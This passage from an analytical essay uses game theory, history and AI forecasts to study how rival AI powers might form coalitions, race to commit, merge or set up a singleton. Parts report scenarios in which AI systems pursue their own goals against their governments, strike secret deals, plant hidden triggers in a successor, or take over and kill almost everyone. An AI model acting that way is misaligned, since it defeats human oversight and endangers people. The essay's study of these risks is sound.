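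Short-sighted powers can always form a bare majority to gang up on the rest, so their number keeps falling. Fifteen near-equal powers would shrink to eight, then five, three, two and one. Something like this happened in the Soviet Union after Lenin fell ill. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev joined Stalin against Trotsky, and then lost to Stalin and Nikolai Bukharin. Stalin next turned on Bukharin, and had all three former allies shot between 1936 and 1938. They may have misjudged Stalin's strength rather than cared too little about the future, but either way he ended up ruling alone.

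The protection also depends on conquest being neither too hard nor too easy. Suppose that defenders have an advantage, so that attackers need well over half of the combined strength to win. One might expect this to make everybody safer. Applying the same rule to 3, 4 and 5 gives a stranger result:

| Share of total strength needed to win | Pair that forms | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
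| More than 56% | B and C | A |
| More than 58% | A and B | C |
| More than 60% | B and C | A |
| More than 65% | A and C | B |
| More than 70% | B and C | A |
| More than 75% | None | None |

If an attacker needs 58% of the combined strength to win, A and B can still overrun C, because together they have 7/12 of the total, or 58.3%. But B has only 4/7 of the pair's strength, or 57.1%, so it can no longer overrun A afterward, and A joins the attack. A moderate defensive advantage therefore removes the fear that kept A out of the pact. If the advantage is large enough that A and B can't overrun C, it prevents the attack.

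Exact equality has a similar effect. If A, B and C each had a strength of 4, two of them could destroy the third and then face each other as equals, with neither holding a majority. A treaty that gave three powers exactly equal strength could therefore make it easier for two of them to join against the third. Among exactly equal powers, the self-enforcing group sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Powers might even arrange such a tie deliberately through how they divide a defeated rival's resources. Acemoglu and colleagues treat each member's power as fixed, an assumption that fits politicians and generals better than owners of factories and data centers, which can be seized. Suppose a war against C uses up 2 of C's 5 units, leaving 3 to share. If A takes 2 and B takes 1, A grows from 3 to 5 and B from 4 to 5, and neither can overrun the other. The tie would last only while the two grew at the same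 rate, unless winning a war took more than a small lead.

### Safe partners make worse neighbours

In 2009 the three economists published a version in which a ruling group can exclude a member without destroying it, and the excluded member keeps its vote. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, A and B now form a pair against C. A refused this pact before, but it is now safe from betrayal. To drop A later, B would need more than half of all 12 votes, and it has only 4. B could get a majority by turning to C, but its share would fall from 4/7 to 4/9. A also gets a larger share with B than with C, because B has less power.

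This result seems to apply directly to powers that can read each other. B could submit a program that never attacks A as long as A keeps its side of the deal. A would read it, see that it was safe, and join the attack on C. Mutual inspection would thus remove C's only protection.

But A's security in the 2009 version comes from C's vote, and the model contains no contracts, so extending it to readable programs is an inference. In the model, C keeps its vote after the pair forms and goes on protecting A for as long as the arrangement lasts. If A and B destroy C, however, only B's own program protects A. Reading that program daily would not help A much, because A might learn that B had decided to attack and still be too weak to stop it. A needs B to be unable to change the program, including through any successor system that B builds later.

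How sure would A have to be? Let *c* be the chance, in A's view, that B's promise will hold, and let *K* again be the cost of the war. If A and B share what is left in proportion to their strengths, A expects *c* × (3/7) × (12 − *K*) from joining, and nothing if B breaks its word. It has 3 under peace, so it joins when

*c* > 7/(12 − *K*).

| War cost *K* | Confidence A needs before it joins |
|---|---|
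| 0 | 58% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 100% |

If the war's losses would be small, a moderately convincing program would be enough to persuade A, even without anything close to proof. At *K* = 5 no promise can persuade it, since the losses would equal everything there is to seize.

The inference therefore holds in a weaker form. Inspection makes a pact against C more likely if it raises A's confidence past the threshold, which requires that A can read B's promise and that B can't revoke it. A could also ask for something closer to the 2009 version, in which A and B take much of C's wealth but let C survive with enough strength to tip a fight between them.

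### Signing mutual defence first

C can use the same technology. If powers can make irrevocable promises, all three could bind themselves to mutual defence before any pair agrees to attack. The earlier mutual-defence program failed against pairs because A and B could still replace their programs together. A pact that none of them could leave, even with a partner's consent, would not have that weakness.

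Suppose that *K* is 2, that winners split their profit evenly, and that each power thinks all three pairs are equally likely to form. All three should then sign the mutual defence agreement, because each expects more under it than from the scramble. A expects 3 rather than an average of 2.83, B expects 4 rather than 3.33, and C expects 5 rather than 3.83.

The powers may not think each pair equally likely to form, though. A and B are each other's best partners if the winners split profits evenly, and if both are confident of ending up together, they would rather wait than sign the pact. The war destroys 2 of the 12 units the powers own, so all three can't be right to expect a gain, but two of them can. C would therefore do well to propose the pact early, while A and B still doubt each other, or to pay them to sign it. C can make the offer without risk by committing to a rule that takes effect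 only when A and B adopt it too.

C may also see the terms of an attack before they take effect, if it can read A's and B's programs. It could then outbid B for A's support, or adopt a rule to destroy enough of its own wealth to make the war unprofitable. This is an advantage of inspection for the weaker side, because the victim of a secret alliance between states has fewer chances to respond.

The advantage lasts only from the first sign of a pact until neither partner can back out. Two governments might need months to negotiate a treaty, but two AI systems could exchange programs and lock them within a second, after which no offer from C would make a difference. There may not even be a negotiation for C to notice. A and B could each run a general rule to join any profitable pact when they can prove that the other will join too, much as two copies of DupocBot cooperate without talking. C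 would then find in their programs the rule that led to the pact, but no plan against C.

A notice period might restore some of the lost time. The three powers could agree to publish any change to their programs 30 days before it takes effect, and to treat an unannounced change as hostile. A and B could still break the rule together, but C could treat the breach as a warning. Seizing data centers and factories takes longer than signing a contract, so C would have some time to respond. The amount of time would depend on how quickly A and B could move against its computers.

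### The race to commit

All of these plans reward the power that commits first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls the general problem a commitment race and describes it for agents who choose actions only by their consequences. Such an agent gives in to a threat that it believes the other side is bound to carry out, so each side gains by binding itself first.

The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If both throw their wheels out at the same moment, they crash. People can seldom bind themselves this firmly, but an AI system might do so by editing its own code.

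If B can predict A's demand before A makes it, and adjusts to it, A has in effect moved first. An agent can therefore gain by fixing its policy before it thinks about what the others will do, so it makes its most lasting decisions when it knows least. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's idea of a fair share as an attack, and they fight a war that neither wanted.

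Delays in checking make the danger worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

When two powers each hurry to improve their own position, they can make a disastrous clash much more likely. Suppose each commits at a random moment within the same hour, and verification takes six minutes. They clash if their commitments fall within six minutes of each other, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If fear of being late makes both commit within the first twelve minutes, the probability rises to 1 − 0.5², or 75%, almost four times as high.

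In the world of 3, 4 and 5, one such clash would occur if A and B irrevocably committed to attack C while C irrevocably committed to destroy everything it owns if attacked. A and B would spend 2 on the war and gain nothing, C would be eliminated, and the world's wealth would fall from 12 to 5. If either side had seen the other's commitment before making its own, the war would not have happened.

Letting each party withdraw a demand that turns out to be incompatible with the other's may fail as a remedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda explains that if B knows A will back down whenever their demands conflict, B can demand as much as it likes, so A may prefer to stay committed. A compulsory waiting period has the same weakness if one side is expected to give way at the end of it.

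Another approach is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that making them brings no gain. Suppose two powers are dividing 10 units, and A considers 5 a fair share for each. If B demands 6, A accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise lets the deal collapse. B then expects a little less than 5, so it would do better to ask for 5. A doesn't need to commit before B or fight over every excessive demand. But this deters B only if B responds to the incentive. If B has already committed to demanding 6, or sincerely believes that 6 is fair, the deal still collapses about one time in six.

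### Making a clash less destructive

The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one of its examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor, and their programs demand 50% and 80%. Because these demands are incompatible, the original programs end with one side setting off a doomsday device. Under the improved programs, both sides keep their demands and don't have to agree on what is fair, but if bargaining fails they try to take over without using the device.

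Some commitments of this kind don't require reading code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises whose breach the other side can detect by watching what happens. One type is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Another replaces the dangerous contest with a "token game", in which the parties only announce moves, having promised to carry out an agreed outcome for each combination of announcements. For example, two powers might each announce "stand firm" or "give way", having agreed to accept a limited loss instead of a war if both stand firm. These methods could suit powers that do not fully trust what they read in each other's programs. But a power may break its promise when one breach is enough to win, since detecting it afterward would not help the victim.

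Making conflict less destructive can harm third parties. The losses that A and B would expect from conquest protected C, so a pact that reduced those losses would make C a more tempting target. The research agenda describes a general form of this problem, in which parties that expect a milder conflict may start by demanding more. It suggests that others will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part gives nobody a reason to raise their demands. With three powers, C would also have to consider whether A and B would still have attacked under the old, more destructive rules, because if not, the improvement has harmed C.

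AI developers might also rule out these solutions by accident. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a less destructive way of bargaining. The agenda predicts that advanced AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not confidently enough to make work on the problem unnecessary.

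### Why weak states seldom unite

History casts doubt on part of the coalition argument. If A, B and C could so easily remove D, one would expect weaker states to routinely combine against the strongest, and many scholars have thought that they do. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that this pattern held only in some settings. Coalitions often formed against the leading land power in Europe. They formed much less often against the leading sea power, and became fewer and smaller as its lead grew. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to sea powers having cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

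Evidence from other regions suggests that Europe was unusual. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compares cases covering more than two thousand years and finds no general tendency for systems of states to return to a balance. In China, the clearest counterexample, several states fought and allied with one another for centuries, much as European states did later, until Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC.

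Hui argues in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* that scholars have concentrated on the forces that check a would-be conqueror and neglected those that help it. Each threatened state would like the others to do the fighting. Some stay neutral, and some join the strongest side. The conqueror can encourage this by dividing and deceiving its opponents, and by reforming its own government so that it can raise larger armies and hold what it takes. Each conquest then provides resources for the next.

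This weakens the prediction that three lesser powers would remove D, and it should also make C feel a little safer from A and B. But much of the difficulty of forming coalitions came from problems that readable programs could reduce. If allies could read each other's plans, they would notice a state that hoped to leave the fighting to others. And if a pact took effect only once enough members had joined, none of them would have to fear standing alone. Coalitions against a leader might therefore become much more common among powers that could inspect one another. Learning agents have already formed alliances in simple games when researchers let them sign contracts.

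The leader could use the same tools. According to the historian Sima Qian, an envoy from Qin promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land in 313 BC if Chu broke its alliance with the state of Qi. After Chu did so, the envoy said he had offered only 6 *li*. If Chu could have read Qin's decision procedure, it would have kept its ally. But if Qin had been willing to give up the land, it could have proved this and won Chu's neutrality far more easily. Inspection therefore helps a leader divide its opponents with real offers, while making it harder to divide them by lying. Which effect matters more depends on whether the leader would rather make concessions to its opponents than deceive them. The leader also needs a promise that will still bind it after it has become much stronger.

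### Rival blocs

Weak powers that don't unite against a leader may still form smaller groups. In an online discussion of whether a leading AI project could come to dominate the world, Kokotajlo agreed that the second to tenth projects could in principle combine and beat the first. But the second to tenth most powerful countries could do the same to the strongest country and seldom do. He expected some projects to ally, resulting in two or three blocs of nearly equal strength.

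He also thought that a broad coalition would have more trouble keeping secrets than a leading project, because staff at each of its many companies might leak or sell what they know. The leader could then use the coalition's research as well as its own. To stop the leaks, the coalition would have to put a few executives and boards in charge, which would make it look less like an open alliance and more like another concentrated power.

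The opposing view is that a broad coalition would look much like today's economy, in which companies pay to use one another's private inventions. A project that refused to sell its technology would earn less, buy fewer chips and fall behind the companies that traded. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a wealthy parent company might support such a project for several years, which could be long enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast the economy grows during the race. If AI were making the rest of the economy grow very quickly, a project living on money raised three years earlier would soon be poor by comparison.

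In the model of distrust, two near-equal blocs are unstable if a bare majority is enough to win, because the slightly stronger one can remove the other. Three near-equal blocs can hold one another in check, because the weaker partner in any pair that attacked the third would fear being next. If defenders have enough of an advantage that a bloc needs 60% of the total to win, two blocs of 52% and 48% would also be safe from each other.

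Suppose twelve equal AI projects form blocs of three, four and five. The members of each bloc can read one another's programs and bind themselves never to separate. If promises between blocs cannot bind, the blocs have the same reason to leave one another alone as A, B and C had. But if two blocs later open their programs to each other and make a pact that neither can revoke, they will have at least seven of the twelve projects between them, and the third bloc will lose its protection. A bloc's members would gain security from letting their partners read their programs, but they would have reason to worry if two rival blocs began inspecting each other.

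## Merging into a single agent

A and B have trouble trusting a pact against C because each partner keeps its own forces and might one day change its program. They could remove this problem by merging. In a merger, two or more AI systems hand their resources to one successor that pursues a combination of their goals. B can't betray A afterward, because no separate B remains. The successor would have a strength of 7 out of 12, more than half, so it could overrun C by itself. If merging is easy, A's fear of being the next victim no longer protects C.

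### Why companies stop growing and AI systems might not

Companies lose money every year because managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Economists call these losses agency costs, and merging companies increases them. Dai pointed out in 2008 that two merging AI systems would need to spend resources on this problem only once, when they checked that the successor they were building would pursue the agreed goals.

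Suppose that trading with each other costs two companies 5 a year. Merging would end this cost but add 8 a year in agency costs, so they would stay separate. Two AI systems with the same trading costs might spend 20 on building and checking a successor, and the merger would pay for itself after four years. Dai also thought that watching a new system being built would be much easier than proving what code an existing one is running.

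On this reasoning, any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Dai was less sure about minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt one combined goal if a trusted third party checked that every member had done so. Such groups might keep combining until only two were left, then stop because there would be no third party to check them.

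*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) describes a route to concentration that doesn't require merging goals. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more customers, and two monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other. Companies still stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AI systems loyal to the chief executive, most of that cost would disappear and the company could become far larger. Dai suggests that some countries might go further and put all their productive resources under one AI system to outcompete countries that didn't.

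If A did this and its strength grew by 10% a year from 3, while the combined strength of B and C grew by 5% a year from 9, A would overtake them after about 24 years. B and C could copy A, which might preserve three powers, but each would be much more centralized than before.

### How two AI systems could merge

A and B would have to agree on what the successor should pursue, build it where both could watch, and then gradually transfer their resources to it. Either could cheat at any stage.

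While A and B are agreeing on goals, A can exaggerate how much it wants something, or how well it would do without a merger. During construction, B can plant a hidden trigger that makes the successor serve B alone. B could also corrupt a treaty inspector that the two built together, but a corrupted inspector would give A false reports, while a corrupted successor would own everything A had. Watching the construction helps only if the watchers understand the system being built, and nobody yet understands trained AI systems well enough for that.

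The transfer has to work between parties that would each cheat if they stood to gain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes two countries that replace their AI systems step by step with a successor bound to their deal. If one side breaks off when the work is 30% complete, it must fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. If each side started with 100 units, the side that broke off would have 70 against 130.

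If the two sides are unequal, the stronger one may be able to defect early in the transfer and win. Suppose A has a strength of 3 and B has 4, both transfer the same fraction of their strength at each step, and the successor fights whichever parent breaks the deal. When each has transferred a fraction *f*, B keeps 4 − 4*f* and faces a combined strength of 3 + 4*f*, so B could win by defecting until *f* reaches one eighth. To prevent this, A can insist that B transfer 0.5 before A transfers anything. B then has 3.5 and faces 3.5, and further transfers only weaken it relative to its opponents.

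A third power makes the transfer much riskier. If C, with its strength of 5, helps B defect, their combined strength is 9 − 4*f* against 3 + 4*f*, so they remain stronger until the merger is three quarters complete. If C helps A defect instead, A and C remain stronger until it is two thirds complete. A merger between two powers in a world of three would therefore have to be very fast, or secret until it was mostly complete.

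Another difficulty is that handing over a copy of a program doesn't remove the original, so B could keep its old program running in a hidden data center. In *AI 2027*, the two sides replace their old chips with new ones that can run only the successor. Each side can still hide some old machines, but once the successor runs most of a country's infrastructure, it is required to find them.

### What the successor would pursue

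The usual proposal is that the successor should maximize a weighted sum of the parties' goals,

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome serves each party, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi had recommended this form for combining the interests of people in a society.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot weights them equally, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. If Alice's weight rises above two thirds, giving her the whole cake scores more than 20, so Bob gets nothing.

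The weights have no meaning until the parties agree on units. If Alice convinced the builders that all her figures should be three times as large, giving her the whole cake would score 45 at equal weights, while splitting it would score only 40. She would therefore get everything under a contract that promised equal treatment.

Critch proved that when a machine serves two parties, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of what each party expects to get, for some choice of weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no change could make it better for one party without making it worse for the other. The proof assumes the machine can choose at random between policies. This fills in any gaps in the set of results it can achieve, so each part of the set's outer edge maximizes the sum for some choice of weights.

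The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal, so the parties have to find weights that give each at least as much as it could get on its own. Sometimes weights alone can't do this. Suppose A and B each value resources in proportion to the amount. With equal weights, every division of their 7 units scores the same, and with unequal weights the party with the larger weight gets all 7.

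Critch suggests adjusting the goals slightly so that only one division is best, for example by making each extra unit worth a little less than the one before. The builders could also have the successor draw lots once and serve only the winner, giving A a 3/7 chance and B a 4/7 chance. On average each party would get back what it brought to the merger, but one of them would end up with nothing.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

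Harsanyi's fixed weights work only if the parties have the same beliefs. Dai proposed in a 2008 message that the successor should average the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. The successor in Critch's proposal instead keeps each party's beliefs separate and lets the weights change, because fixed weights can rule out a bargain that both parties would prefer to an even split.

In the cake example, suppose Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show a red tint on the cake, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to a split, which gives each 20. No robot with fixed weights can offer the bet, because at any fixed weights at least one of them expects less than 27.

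The general rule is that the successor must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must shift its weights towards the party that predicts its observations better. After it has observed *o*, the ratio of the weights is

(*w*₁ / *w*₂) × (*P*₁(*o*) / *P*₂(*o*)),

where *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to that observation, taking the successor's own actions as given.

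Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, A thinks an event 80% likely, and B thinks it 20% likely. If the event happens, the weights become 4 to 1. If two more such events follow, with the same disagreement each time, the weights reach 64 to 1:

| Events that have happened | Weights, A to B | A's share of resources | Chance of this, according to A | Chance of this, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
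| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% | | |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 94% | 64% | 4% |
| Three | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 51% | 0.8% |

The third column assumes that each party values every doubling of its resources equally, so the successor divides resources in proportion to the weights. If the parties instead valued resources in proportion to the amount, A would get everything after the first event.

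B agreed to this because it thought a run of three such events had less than a 1% chance. Before the first event, A and B each expected their own weight to rise from 50% to 68% on average, and they can't both be right. In the cake example, if the camera actually showed red half the time, each person would get an average of 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from a split.

A merger between equals can therefore become one party's rule without a war or a broken promise. It would be stable in the sense of avoiding war, but B's share would still collapse, and its influence could shrink to almost nothing.

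Mutual inspection might reduce the danger. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Such disagreement should be less common if each can examine the evidence the other has seen. He notes that a party with useful evidence might trade it for a larger weight. The parties could also insist on fixed weights, but each would then have to turn down a bet it expected to win.

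The theorem assumes that the parties report their goals and beliefs honestly. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems a workable system would still have to solve, because a party may gain by exaggerating its fallback or how much the machine's decisions affect it.

### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027* describes one way such a deal might come about. An American and a Chinese AI system design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which appears in both of the scenario's endings.

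In one ending, America and China have built huge arsenals by 2029. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, that would be designed to want both countries to flourish. Both countries install new chips while monitors watch. But neither AI system shares its government's goals, and Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

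In the other ending, only the American system does what its overseers want. The Chinese system secretly offers a deal, and the American system gets most of the resources in space because the American side is stronger. Consensus-1 mainly enforces the treaty in this ending. The new chips can run only Consensus-1, and once they are a large majority in both countries, either government would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other country.

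Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody could build such a successor today. They expect it to be easy once researchers can reliably make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because a treaty could serve as that specification. They therefore assume that people or AI systems will already have solved the problem that makes joint construction hard to trust.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has more competitors. Elara-3 serves the United States, while Deep-2 in China and a stolen system called Agent-4 serve themselves. Deep-2 and Agent-4 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they would probably lose a war. Yet they negotiate 50% of space for Deep-2 and 25% for Agent-4, leaving 25% for Elara-3. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a guaranteed small share to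 a gamble for all of it. The shares depend more on each side's willingness to fight than on its strength.

The transfer is also slow, because the three systems need nearly a year to make enough chips that run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, which throws the economy into disarray.

Neither scenario is evidence that AI systems will merge. The second scenario's author borrowed Consensus-1 from the first, so the agreement between the two scenarios doesn't count for much. The author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, ran into problems with both, and couldn't say whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The author thought the deal might well have collapsed into a world war, and wrote the version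 in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the pattern of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies.

Consensus-1 also differs from what Dai had in mind. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3, Deep-2 and Agent-4 create it as an arbiter between them. It is stronger than any of them, but they haven't merged. All three continue to exist and pursue their own goals.

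### Shared law instead of shared goals

People who want different things already live together under common laws, and the economist Robin Hanson applies this point to AI in *Prefer Law To Values* (Overcoming Bias). He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could earn a living and not fear theft or violence, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property, he argues, people could live well on their savings even after robots had far outstripped them.

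Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why the strong seldom break such a law. Short people could in principle band together and kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because the conspiracy would be hard to organize and partly because blond people might be the next victims and nobody knows where the killing would end. A well-integrated target group would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another victim.

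A refuses to join B against C because of the same fear, and readable programs could weaken Hanson's argument in the same way. They make a conspiracy easy to organize, and conspirators can use them to prove to one another that the killing will stop. The intended victims may still get early warning by reading the programs too.

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties let strangers live in peace, even strangers as different as people and robots, as long as each knows what behavior to expect and can translate what the others say. Powers that can inspect one another would know what behavior to expect better than any human societies have.

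Dai replied in 2019 that AI systems able to merge would have no use for law among themselves, so people who relied on sharing that law would lose its protection. Hanson doubted that AI would be so much better at coordination, since even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that most of the cost of coordination in the real world seems to come from differences in values, which a merger would remove, and pointed to the waste inside large organizations, where people shirk, build private empires and spend money watching one another. That waste supports the claim that differences in values are costly, but it doesn't show that a merger would remove misunderstandings or honest errors, which could be large in a merged agent that ran a planet.

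Pluralists object that a merger would be bad even if it worked. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Mark Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, describes civilization as an existing superintelligence that combines the abilities of many people and institutions to solve problems none could solve alone. It serves human interests to the extent that it favors voluntary cooperation. Miller and his co-authors warn that work towards a single AI system with good values could end in a different kind of takeover. They instead want many AI systems that hold one another in check, much as the branches of government do under the American constitution.

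Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) disputes several parts of this. It argues that constitutional checks work because politicians have only a limited ability to collude, and that AI systems might collude far better. It also disputes the book's suggestion that a single shared goal would bring back the failures of Soviet central planning, in which distant officials lacked the local knowledge they needed. A shared goal doesn't require central decisions. Companies that pay their staff in shares bring everyone closer to one goal, and may therefore trust their employees more and plan less centrally. A merged successor could likewise run thousands of competing teams with different theories and strategies.

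The reply succeeds against the charge of inefficiency, but the book also objects to concentrated power. It cites history to warn that powerful positions attract people who want power, and it would prevent a unipolar takeover "at all costs". Bayesian Investor rejects that phrase because he thinks life under a world dictator would be better than human extinction, but he agrees that trying to install a benevolent dictator would be very risky. Competing teams inside a successor wouldn't reduce the risk much, because the successor could dissolve them at any time, while a power in a multipolar world can't simply dissolve its rivals.

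### Whether AI systems could merge at all

Today's AI systems are built on neural networks, which have no line of code that states their goals. Whatever goals they have are encoded somewhere in billions of learned numbers. Critics therefore say that it makes little more sense to speak of two AI systems adding up their goals than of two people doing so, and that reading each other's code would be like comparing brain scans.

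Dai answered that AI systems wouldn't need to write their goals down. They might isolate the parts of their networks that represent those goals and train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs. If goals couldn't be separated from the rest of the network, designers could probably still make AI systems with separable goals that were nearly as capable. Those systems could merge, so they would outcompete the ones that couldn't. Even without separable goals, two systems could negotiate over a successor's values and train it to match.

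The competitive argument holds only if merging brings a large advantage and systems suited to merging exist early enough to use it. If the leading powers all run on networks that are hard to inspect, a slightly weaker design that is easier to inspect may never get the resources to challenge them. Training a successor to match an agreement is more plausible with current methods, but A and B would have to trust the training, which could introduce hidden triggers.

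Bargaining over shares is a separate obstacle. Critics point out that married couples argue over the dishes even though they could easily enforce a deal. Dai thought enforcement was usually the greater problem. In Dai's example, everyone knows that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war that would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, but A would attack anyway if it lost the roll. Rolling would therefore raise B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B refuses. A merger solves this because A would no longer have a separate army with which to attack.

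Dai's example works well for two powers whose strengths are common knowledge, but it leaves much unsettled when there are three. Suppose A, B and C discuss a merger that would give them weights of 3, 4 and 5, in proportion to their wealth, and that a war costs 2. A and B would together have 7 of the 12 units in this merger, but they would have 10 if they merged without C and conquered it. C would rather accept a weight of 1 than be conquered, which leaves 11 for A and B. As with shares of wealth, some pair could gain by merging without the third whatever weights are proposed, so the result depends on who merges first. All three powers might voluntarily join the same successor, with one of them holding only a twelfth of the weight because it signed last.

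Another objection is that AI systems will get better at coordination, but only gradually. Power would then concentrate gradually too, and people could notice the trend and slow it down while they were still in charge. Law and trade would also have time to adapt, as they have to earlier shifts in power.

Dai answers that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating, and that competition will eventually favor them. This is compatible with slow progress along the way, but slow progress in ability doesn't guarantee slow change in behavior. In the earlier example with a war cost of 2, A needed 70% confidence in B's promise before it would join an attack on C. If its confidence started at 60% and rose by two points a year, A would stay out for five years and then join. Watching only for attacks or mergers would give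 no warning, so observers would have a much better chance of anticipating the change if they measured how well AI systems could verify each other's commitments.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A merger of all the powers would clearly create a singleton. A treaty among powers that remain separate is harder to classify, because Bostrom defines a singleton by the highest agency's ability to prevent threats and control major matters, not by how many members it has. He adds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, a wasteful rush to colonize space, and extreme inequality.

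A narrow arms treaty falls well short of a merger into a single agent. Kokotajlo supports a proposal called Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a treaty without a single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own AI companies and could verify what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in data centers large enough to declare, and that the monitoring hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. Such a treaty would solve one coordination problem and leave taxes, borders and most other matters to its members, who could abandon it.

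A common code can bring agents much closer to acting as one without any central office. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor compliance well enough, the rest join out of self-interest. He counts such a code as a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across the whole world. The mutual-defence program among A, B and C is also self-enforcing, but it specifies little beyond whom to fight. It also breaks down when a war costs only 2, because two members can then gain by dropping it together.

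A joint enforcer is a separate agent with power of its own. Bostrom allows for a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, performs a few other minimal tasks and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario goes further, running on most of the world's AI chips, holding AI development to a speed limit and later overseeing the division of space.

| Arrangement | Can it prevent threats to itself? | What does it control? | Is it a singleton? |
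|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No, members can leave | AI development, through each government | No |
| Mutual-defence program that members can replace | Only if no pair gains by leaving | Who may attack whom | No |
| Common code that governs most conduct | Yes, if nearly everyone enforces it | Most major matters | Yes |
| Joint enforcer that only keeps the peace | Yes | Security and borders | Borderline |
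| Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario | Yes, once it runs on most chips | AI development and the division of space | Yes |
| Merger of all powers | Yes | Everything | Yes |

The borderline case matters most for A, B and C because they might want an enforcer that only kept the peace. Each would keep its own goals and factories, and, unlike in a merger, its share would not depend on who had made the better forecasts. Bostrom doesn't specify in his definition how many major matters an agency must control, so people could describe the same arrangement as a durable balance of three powers or as a world with a single power.

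Who can change the enforcer matters more than what it is called. If A, B and C can shut it down by unanimous vote, they jointly keep final authority, but if nobody can, the enforcer has that authority, even if it only ever stops wars. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever, and warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A world of separate states has some protection against this, since people can leave a failing state, and other states can overtake it or intervene. An enforcer that nobody could switch off would preserve those protections only if its builders had limited it to keeping the peace and had correctly defined what that meant.

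## Partial and unequal inspection

Most of the pacts, treaties and mergers that A, B and C might make depend on each power being nearly certain what the others will do. Real inspection would probably leave more doubt than that, and some powers would be better at it than others. Partial transparency is inspection that reveals something about another party's decision procedure without fully identifying it. It can still support cooperation, though often only when transparency is above a certain level. When only one side can inspect the other, the inspecting side isn't always the one that benefits.

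### Deciding on incomplete information

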